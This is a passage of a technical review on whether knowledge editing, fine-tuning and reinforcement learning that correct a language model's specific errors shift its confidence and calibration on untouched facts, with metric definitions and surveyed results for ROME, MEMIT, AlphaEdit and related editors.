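# Does correcting a language model's specific errors change how confident it is in general?

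## What counts as a correction, and what counts as confidence

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers can correct a wrong answer by changing the weights. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its developers train it to answer Canberra, check that it now does, and then ask it a hundred other questions about rivers, chemical elements and film directors. The facts in these questions are untouched, meaning that no edit or training example mentioned them. The model may well give the same hundred answers as before, but it is harder to tell whether it gives them with the same confidence.

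Few researchers have directly asked whether correcting a language model's specific errors changes how confident it is in general. Most of the evidence comes from related work on editing benchmarks, confidence training and reasoning models, and researchers define both "correction" and "confidence" in different ways. Two experiments that seem to contradict each other have often measured different quantities, or the same quantity on different questions.

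### Ways to correct a model

A correction is a change to a model's weights meant to replace a particular wrong answer with the right one. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) defines as further training of an already trained model on additional examples. In the example of Australia's capital, the developers supply the question with "Canberra" as the target answer, and training adjusts the weights to make "Canberra" more probable after that question.

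Fine-tuning can update every weight, or it can freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. The usual add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a large weight matrix $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$), LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

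Knowledge editing is narrower still, a small targeted change that makes the model give a new answer about one fact. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two aims that can conflict. The new answer has to take hold, and the rest of the model's behaviour has to stay the same, a property called locality. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. The first, which includes ROME and MEMIT, finds the weights that contribute most to the fact and rewrites them. The second can adjust weights throughout the model; it includes MEND, which trains small helper networks to turn an ordinary training update into an edit. The third, which includes IKE, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, so it changes the model's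 answers in one conversation without correcting the model.

In much of the editing literature, experimenters install an answer that the model would not otherwise have given, rather than correcting an error, so that they can easily see whether the edit worked. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship to Syria. The name of a dataset does not reliably show whether the edits are true. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) presents ZsRE as a test of error correction and CounterFact as a test of counterfactual updates, but Hasegawa and colleagues used ZsRE with new answers that were false. A false edit clashes with what else the model has learned about the subject, and a true one presumably fits better, so results from false edits are only indirect evidence about real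 corrections.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers, often called RLVR, trains a model without showing it the right answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model generates several answers to a question, and a program compares each with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common variant, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that question. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the question adds nothing to the update. The method can therefore reinforce only answers that the model already produces some of the time. The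 reward also has no term for confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model was nearly certain of.

This is a correction only in a loose sense, because developers apply it to large sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and code, without targeting a specific mistake. It is relevant here because it is a standard way to reduce models' errors.

### Where confidence shows

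Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the most direct sign of confidence is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer of $L$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the equivalent of 0.6 per token. Cacioli cautions that this partly measures fluency, so a familiar phrase can raise it. In models that reason at length before answering, it also matters which part of the reasoning is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that after reinforcement learning on checked answers, token probabilities early in the reasoning poorly predicted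 whether the answer would be right, and later ones predicted it better.

Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. It is the only kind of confidence most chatbot users see. It is also coarse. Before any special training, the two models that Steyvers and colleagues tested mostly reported values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A correction could therefore shift token probabilities modestly without changing the stated confidence.

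The third sign of confidence is abstention, or declining to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured all three signs on the same thousand multiple-choice questions. The models abstained roughly as if they were comparing their confidence with a threshold, and stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probability.

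If abstention depends on a threshold as well as on confidence, training can change it through either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), adding one line that told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% without changing any weights. So a model that abstains more often after a correction may have become less confident in its answers, or it may only have learned that abstaining is an acceptable reply.

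### Caution, calibration and discrimination

Caution is a lower general level of confidence, or more frequent abstention, whether or not the model's record warrants it. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 80%, 80% should be right. The standard measure of mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each:

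$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

There are $B$ bins and $N$ answers, $n_b$ of them in bin $b$; $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of those that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. ECE gives the size of the mismatch without its direction. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore also use a signed version, the miscalibration score:

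$$\mathrm{MCS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)$$

Without the absolute value, the binning no longer affects the sum, which equals average confidence minus overall accuracy. A positive result means overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a signed gap of 0.09.

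The signed gap also has a weakness, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 70% right. Its signed gap is zero, but its ECE is 0.1. This is a practical concern because Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

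Neither number measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The second is right 80% of the time, and assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.16, but it is more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

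AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that difference. It is the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the other scores 1.

The risk-coverage curve puts discrimination in terms of use. Rank the answers from most to least confident and let the model give only those at the top. The share it gives is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the risk. Plotting risk at every level of coverage produces the curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the average of those error rates:

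$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident answers}}{i}$$

This measure averages the running error rate as answers are added from most to least confident, and a lower average is better. Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is about 0.20. If both errors ranked last, the average would be 0.13, the lowest any ranking could achieve with two errors in five answers. Some researchers therefore subtract this minimum and report the excess, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does. AUROC also depends on accuracy, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), so a comparison before and after a correction is clearest when accuracy has not changed.

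### Two worked cases

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets seven right. Its signed gap, which is confidence minus accuracy, is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The developers correct two of the three errors and test the same ten questions again. The model now gets nine right and still reports 90% confidence on each, so the gap is zero. By this measure the model is now perfectly calibrated, although its confidence hasn't changed. On a hundred other questions of the same difficulty that the developers didn't use for corrections, the model still reports 90% confidence and gets seventy right, so the gap is still 0.2.

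In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy, which by itself narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying calibration problem. A smaller gap on the corrected questions is therefore no evidence of a general change in confidence, which can only be tested on questions that were not corrected.

In the other case, the model's confidence changes. Before the correction, it answers fifty untouched questions with 95% confidence and gets forty right, and answers another fifty with 85% confidence and gets thirty right. Afterwards it gives the same answers, but its confidence is twenty points lower on all hundred, at 75% and 65%.

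| On the hundred untouched questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 70% |
| Signed gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The model has become more cautious and better calibrated, but it separates its right answers from its wrong ones exactly as well as before. Any change that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves that separation unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this when they rescale their models' token probabilities, which improves ECE without changing AUROC.

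The drop can still matter in practice. If the models answer only when their confidence is above 70%, the old model answers everything and makes thirty errors, while the new one answers fifty questions and makes ten. But a user of the old model could get the same result by raising the threshold to 90%. Better discrimination would leave fewer errors at the same coverage, which no change of threshold can do.

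### Possible effects on untouched facts

If accuracy on the untouched facts stays the same, a correction can have any of these effects on confidence in them:

| Effect | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged |
| More caution | lower | may not change |
| More confidence | higher | may not change |
| Better discrimination | may not change | higher |
| Worse discrimination | may not change | lower |

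Some of these changes can occur together. For example, a model can become more cautious and also worse at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. More caution improves calibration if the model was overconfident to begin with, but worsens it if the model was underconfident.

Researchers' results and aims suggest four views of how corrections affect confidence. The first is that a correction changes only the fact corrected. Designers of editing methods aim for this, though Liu and colleagues argue that the usual checks of locality can miss shifts in probability. The second is that editing disturbs confidence in other facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, offers evidence that discrimination on untouched facts is worse after a thousand edits, most of them counterfactual. The third is that training on right answers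 makes a model more confident about everything. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports average confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during reinforcement learning on checked answers. The fourth is that developers can teach general caution by training for it directly. Steyvers and colleagues give this some support with models that learned to state better-matched confidence and kept part of the gain on new subjects.

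## The view that a correction changes only the fact corrected

On this view, correcting one fact leaves the model exactly as confident in its other facts as it was before. Few designers of editing methods have measured confidence, so the argument for this view relies mostly on how edits work and how little they change beyond their target.

### How a rank-one edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model tended to lose the answer, "Seattle". Then they restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly through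 the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads a subject's name. The value $Wk$ is the vector that comes out, and it carries what the model recalls about that subject. To make an edit, ROME first computes the subject's key $k_*$, averaging over texts in which the name follows different random words. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally, it changes $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ while the values of other keys move as little as possible:

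$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises which directions keys usually point in, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the change in $W$ by the key $k$ of some other fact gives the edit's side effect on that fact:

$$(\hat W-W)\,k = (v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The term in brackets is the change the edit makes for its own subject, and the fraction is the share of that change that $k$ receives. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction is the overlap between the two keys. A key that overlaps the edited one by 0.1 then receives a tenth of the change, and a key at right angles to it receives none. With a realistic $C$, overlap counts for less in directions that many keys share.

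Meng and colleagues tested single edits on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using CounterFact, a new set of 21,919 false statements. They checked whether the model still preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true. It did so 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit, but only 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same statement. In one example, which changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, two other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while ROME left his field unchanged.

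### From one edit to a thousand

The side effects of many edits can add up even when each edit alone is nearly local. Suppose a thousand edits each make a change of the same size, and each edited key overlaps the key of some untouched fact by 0.01. Each edit then passes on a hundredth of its change to that fact. If the signs are random, the side effects mostly cancel, and their typical total is $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3 of one edit's change. If the signs are all the same, the total is $0.01\times 1000$, or ten times one edit's change. If each edit made the model slightly more confident, the effects would add up in this second way.

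Repeated ROME edits do run into trouble. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9% when they applied ROME one fact at a time. Their own method, MEMIT, kept it at 26.6% because it solves for all the new facts together:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

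Here $K_1$ contains the keys of the new facts, and $R$ contains the gap between the value each key should return and the one it returns now. $C_0$ summarizes ordinary keys in the same way as ROME's $C$, with a weight that sets how strongly the method protects old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, so that each layer contributes a roughly equal part.

The inserted facts were true, so this result bears more directly on real corrections than most. But the locality test was weak because it used unrelated questions from the ZsRE dataset. The ROME experiments had already shown that such questions reveal little of the damage, since side effects are most likely on neighbouring subjects. MEMIT also does worse when edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to make successive counterfactual edits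 to GPT-J and found that performance on neighbouring subjects declined continuously, though more slowly than with ROME.

### Projecting edits away from other facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the overlap altogether. Their method takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample of what the model should keep, and finds the directions that those keys don't use. $P$ is the projection onto these unused directions, which mathematicians call the null space. AlphaEdit replaces each edit $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$ before adding it to the weights. For any key $k_0$ in the sample, $Pk_0=0$, and so:

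$$(W+\Delta P)\,k_0 = Wk_0$$

For example, suppose keys have three coordinates, and the third is zero in every sampled key. The edited key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Under the ROME formula with $C$ as the identity, a sampled key (1, 0, 0) would receive 0.6 of the change. AlphaEdit restricts the edit to the third coordinate, so the sampled key receives none of the change, while the edited key can still receive all of it.

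This comes closest to proving the patch view, and it applies to confidence as well as answers. If the correction leaves the layer's output unchanged for every token of a question, it also leaves every later calculation unchanged, including the probabilities of the answer.

But the guarantee holds only for the sampled keys. In the same example, a fact outside the sample with the key (0, 0.8, 0.6) would receive 0.48 of the change from the plain edit but 0.75 from the projected one, because the projected edit acts only through the third coordinate. The null space is also approximate. Real keys use almost every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01.

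In their experiments, 2,000 counterfactual edits lowered Llama 3's score on neighbouring subjects from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's projection greatly reduced the damage to other facts but did not prevent it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced this result in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, Llama 3 preferred the new answer to the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, held steady until about the same point and then fell sharply. On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, most edits failed.

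### Storing each change separately

Some editing methods avoid the problem by leaving the shared weights as they are. GRACE, for example, stores a changed internal activation for each edited question and uses it only when a new question is close enough to that one. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to confidence. Its editor, SoftEdit, is for questions with several plausible answers. If 60% of people give a certain answer, the edited model should give that answer with 60% probability.

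For each edit, SoftEdit learns a small change to the model's last weight matrix, limited to the rows for tokens that appear in the plausible answers. It stores the change with a vector that represents the question. For a new question, the system finds the nearest stored one. If the two are close enough, a small language model checks whether the new question is a paraphrase of the stored one. If it is, the system adds the stored change to the weights for that answer only. If either check fails, the original model answers with its original confidence.

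Qiu and colleagues tested SoftEdit on three language models, with more than 7,000 edits to each. They scored how closely each model's probabilities matched people's answers, from 0 to 1. On the edited questions the score rose from at most 0.04 to at least 0.93, and on rephrased versions it reached 0.70 to 0.73. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities by a single factor, did not help, partly because different questions needed different adjustments. In this task, at least, the models had no single level of confidence that one general correction could fix.

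Even so, models using SoftEdit kept their original answers to only 69% to 77% of unrelated questions, presumably because the system sometimes retrieved a change it should have rejected. A version of GRACE adapted to the same task kept at least 97%, but gave an acceptable answer to only 9% to 35% of rephrased questions. Matching the spread of people's answers is also different from knowing how likely a factual answer is to be right.

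*EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a memory where most entries serve one fact. After 5,000 edits, 91% of the edited facts shared no updated entry with another, and 48 of the 49 failed edits were among the remaining 9%. This fits the overlap calculation, since edits interfere where they share storage. But separate storage makes edits local by design, so the system's success is not evidence that ordinary changes to shared weights are local too.

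### Whether edits reach implied facts

Another argument for the patch view is that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, so a model edited to give the first fact should also give the second. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test such consequences. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions about facts that the model could already give correctly before the edit. The weight editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the tests. For edits to popular subjects in GPT-J, ROME got 5.5% of the logical implications right.

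Later work found the same difficulty. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of logical steps from the edited fact increases, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical implication the hardest kind of ripple effect. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best method on RippleEdits, retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt, scored only 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Every weight editor tested did worse.

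Supporters of this view argue from these results that if an edit is too narrow to change a model's answers about the direct consequences of a fact, it is unlikely to change the model's general level of confidence, which is much less closely related to the fact. Work on unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge of a topic, gives this argument some support. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *RippleBench* and found that accuracy dropped most on questions close to the removed topic and less on more distant ones.

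An edit that fails to update an implied fact can still change what the model says about it, sometimes replacing an answer with an abstention. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 such failures, all involving facts the model had known before the edit. After ROME edits, the model still gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In 31% to 45% it abstained, with replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

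Edits also worsened the model's recall of other facts about the same subject. Changing a model's answer about Prince's siblings should not change its answer about his mother, but after edits, GPT-2 got only 34% to 39% of questions of this kind right. This is unsurprising given ROME's formula, because the key depends mainly on the subject's name and very little on what the question asks about it. The edit therefore applies almost in full to a question about Prince's mother.

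None of this shows how an edit affects more distant facts. As Cohen and colleagues point out, RippleEdits doesn't test whether editing the capital of France affects a model's answer about the population of Poland. The argument from narrowness also holds only if confidence has to change in the same way as an implied fact. An implied fact changes correctly only if the model combines the new fact with others it knows, but confidence could change without that reasoning if the edit alters weights that other answers also use.

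### Negated questions and shared weights

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that edits attach a new word to a subject without changing what the model knows. They applied nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to two models. One edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then answered "English" even when given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" to complete.

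After one set of counterfactual edits with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary questions and 72.2% of negated ones. When asked whether statements of the same facts were true or false, it judged only 37.3% in line with the edit. Giving the new answer to negated questions was less of a problem on another dataset, where MEMIT edits to Llama 3 succeeded 77.5% of the time but carried over to only 6.2% of negated questions.

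These results partly support the patch view and partly contradict it. If an edit doesn't even change whether the model judges the newly installed statement to be true, the edit is narrow and seems unlikely to change the model's confidence in general. But edits also miss some questions about the corrected fact and affect answers to others that only mention its subject.

A more serious objection is that different edits appear to rely on some of the same weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a mask, which sets chosen weights to zero, to undo 3,000 counterfactual edits, and then tested it on 1,700 others. Masks that removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer reversed 68% to 82% of the unseen edits made with ROME or MEMIT. A mask trained on some edits should have little effect on the rest if every edit were a separate patch.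 With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later layers give it too much attention, and the model no longer gives the original answer. If a thousand edits all work through the same weights, their side effects need not have random signs, and the total could be closer to ten times one edit's change than to 0.3. This is an inference, because the experiment did not measure how side effects add up. It also did not include AlphaEdit.

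The same experiment also measured perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a broad check on the models' probabilities. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, and it rises when the model gives less probability to the words that actually follow. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but Llama 3.2's only from 9.46 to 9.59. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits left GPT-2 XL's perplexity almost unchanged at 17.9 and raised Llama 3.2's to 10.78. By this measure, some methods and models come close to changing only the corrected fact, while in others a single edit can disturb predictions about unrelated text.

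### What the standard tests leave out

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), editing researchers have traditionally tested whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is rephrased, and whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged (locality). All three tests concern the model's answers. The locality test usually checks either that the model's top answer on other questions is unchanged or, as in CounterFact, that the right answer is still more probable than the one the edit installed.

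A model can pass both versions while its confidence changes a great deal. Suppose an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, and the test asks about Magic Johnson. The edit lowers the probability the model gives "basketball" from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises "baseball" from 0.01 to 0.05. Basketball is still the top answer and far more probable than baseball, so the edit counts as perfectly local even though the model is much less sure.

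The original ROME experiments did include a finer measure, the average difference between the probabilities of the right answer and the installed one on neighbouring subjects. In GPT-J, single ROME edits reduced this difference by more than a quarter, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, while the share of neighbouring questions that passed the test fell only from 83.0% to 78.9%. The difference can shrink because the right answer becomes less probable or because the installed one becomes more probable, and it doesn't measure effects on distant facts. To find out whether editing changes confidence in those facts, researchers have to measure the probabilities of the model's own answers before and after.

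## The view that editing facts disturbs confidence in other facts

On this view, an edit can change a model's confidence in its answers to other questions, or how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even when the answers stay the same. Most measurements of confidence after editing concern the edited fact or closely related questions, and very few concern unrelated facts.

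### Confidence in the edited fact

Language models often assign higher probabilities to edited facts than to facts from their original training. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Before editing, the models assigned an average probability of 39% to 52% to facts they had learned in training. After edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that can install many facts at once, the new answers averaged 92% to 99%. They averaged 75% to 98% with AlphaEdit and 65% to 77% with MEMIT.

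These editors search for an internal value that makes the new answer probable, and they continue well after it has become the most probable answer. Gupta and colleagues tried stopping the search at that point. The average probability of the edited facts fell to between 14% and 61%, depending on the editor and model, yet more of the edits held after 10,000 had been made. With MEMIT on Llama 2, the share of successful edits rose from 81% to 88%, and the score on neighbouring subjects from 61% to 66%. Pushing edited facts towards certainty therefore seems to cause some of the damage to other facts, although the score on neighbouring subjects did not improve for MEMIT on Llama 3.

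They also found that the edited weight matrices grew. In Llama 3, the matrices' overall size rose to more than ten times the original under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit. Larger weights produce larger outputs, so the edited layers have more influence on every answer, including answers about facts that were not edited.

Hasegawa and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of overconfidence. They edited ten models with ROME, MEND and IKE, then asked about each edited fact twice, once in the wording used for the edit and once reworded. They counted the new, false answer as correct after editing and the old, true one as correct before. Their tables give accuracy and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, and adding the two gives average confidence. For the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, edited with ROME, the figures are:

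| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing, reworded question | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| After editing, original wording | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| After editing, reworded question | 67.3% | 51.6% |

The edit raised the model's confidence on reworded questions from 9% to 52%. Hasegawa and colleagues call the result underconfidence because accuracy rose even further, not because the edit made the model more cautious.

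The two findings are therefore compatible. Both groups found very high probabilities on the original wording. Gupta and colleagues compared them with the probabilities of facts the model already knew, which makes 92% look extreme. Hasegawa and colleagues compared them with accuracy, and 92% is slightly too low for a model that answers correctly 97.5% of the time. The larger shortfall appears only on rewordings, which the editor's search did not include.

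Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an editor only has to make the new answer more probable than any other. If "Syria" has a probability of 50% and no other answer has more than 10%, a model that always picks its most probable answer will give "Syria" every time, and the edit has succeeded. This explanation fits reworded questions better than original ones, because the editors raise the new answer's probability far more than necessary for the original wording. Their measure of confidence also matters, because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which makes long answers look less confident than short ones. For example, two tokens at 0.8 each give only 0.64.

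With ROME, confidence fell relative to accuracy on reworded questions from the main dataset in all ten models, and nine ended up underconfident. MEND gave mixed results and often failed to install the new answer. IKE also left several models underconfident. Mistral, for example, gave the new answer to 82% of reworded questions with an average confidence of 63%. Since IKE doesn't change the weights, weight changes can't be the only cause of this kind of underconfidence.

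Half of the models were chat versions, which developers had trained further on people's judgements of their answers. These models tended to be more overconfident before editing, so the drop in confidence often left them better calibrated. *The Effect of Knowledge Editing Methods on Confidence Calibration* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the work, also concludes that successful edits tend to produce underconfidence, which the earlier training on human feedback partly offsets.

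### Rewordings, neighbours and later edits

A single edit can also make a model's answers less consistent. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote six rewordings of each edited question and sampled five answers to each. They converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured two kinds of scatter. One is how far the five answers to the same wording lie from their average. The other is how far the averages for different wordings lie from each other. Their uncertainty score $U$ is the mean of the two, and they report how much it grows:

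$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

The score rose by between 12% and 87% for every combination of editor, model and dataset that Gu and colleagues tested. It measures how varied the answers are, so it can rise because the answers state more different facts or because they word the same fact in more ways. To check whether the increase corresponded to worse answers, Gu and colleagues had people rate answers to 20 edited questions and to related questions on a scale from 0 to 5. Ratings fell for both sets of questions after editing, and ROME, the editor with the largest increase in uncertainty, had the lowest ratings. AlphaEdit passed the usual locality test 96% of the time, but its ratings on one group of related questions fell from 3.6 to 2.9.

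The locality test can miss this because it often checks only the first token of an answer. In one example, an edit made the model generate the claim that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model's answer about Steph Curry was that the Golden State Warriors had been his only team. Afterwards, its answer was that he had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. Both answers began with "The Golden State Warriors", so the edit got a perfect score on the test.

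The interference is much stronger when the prompt mentions the edited subject, and the model can then be confidently wrong. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports tests of ROME on GPT-J with other questions about the edited subject. On average, the model gave the installed answer, which was wrong for these questions, a probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. When the question was about a neighbouring subject but the prompt also mentioned the edited one, the averages were 24.9% and 10.5%.

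Edits can weaken each other as well. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) used AlphaEdit to teach a small Llama model unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. They then made up to 200 further edits about other objects and measured the probabilities the model gave to five possible answers to the original question. As the edits accumulated, the probability of the taught answer fell gradually and the other answers gained slightly. The later edits did not target the butter knife, so this is a small example of editing lowering confidence in other facts. But a fact recently added by editing may be more fragile than one the model learned in its original training.

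Some of the earliest evidence about confidence in other facts came from work on social bias. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) edited models to change one person's native language, citizenship, birthplace or other properties, then tested people for whom the new value was already true. If an edit changed a Dutch mathematician's native language to English, they checked how strongly the model still preferred English to Dutch for Barack Obama. MEMIT edits lowered the confidence of Mistral's chat version in about a third of the combinations of racial group and property. Across the five models, confidence in facts about Black, East Asian and Jewish people was the most affected. With MEND on GPT-J, changing someone's citizenship to an African or Asian country lowered confidence in the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from those continents, while the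 effect on citizens of North American countries was weaker. Averaging over all neighbouring facts would hide these differences.

### Untouched facts after a thousand edits

All of these tests involve facts closely related to the edited ones. Anand instead tested questions that shared no subject with any edit. The experiment concerns a common situation in which a search system supplies passages with a question, and the model has to choose between a passage and what it learned in training.

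For each question $q$, Anand took the answer the unedited model gave from memory, $y_{\text{mem}}$, and an alternative, $y_{\text{alt}}$. With a passage $c$ in the prompt, the margin between them is

$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

The sign of the margin shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how confident the model is in that choice. If the passage favours the alternative, and the model gives the alternative a probability of 0.6 and its remembered answer 0.2, the margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so the model moderately prefers the alternative. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.9, the margin is about −4.5, and the model strongly prefers its remembered answer.

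Each question came with four passages. One agreed with the model's memory. The other three asserted the same alternative, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A reliable model would accept the update and reject the false claims, with large margins where it is right and small ones where it might be wrong.

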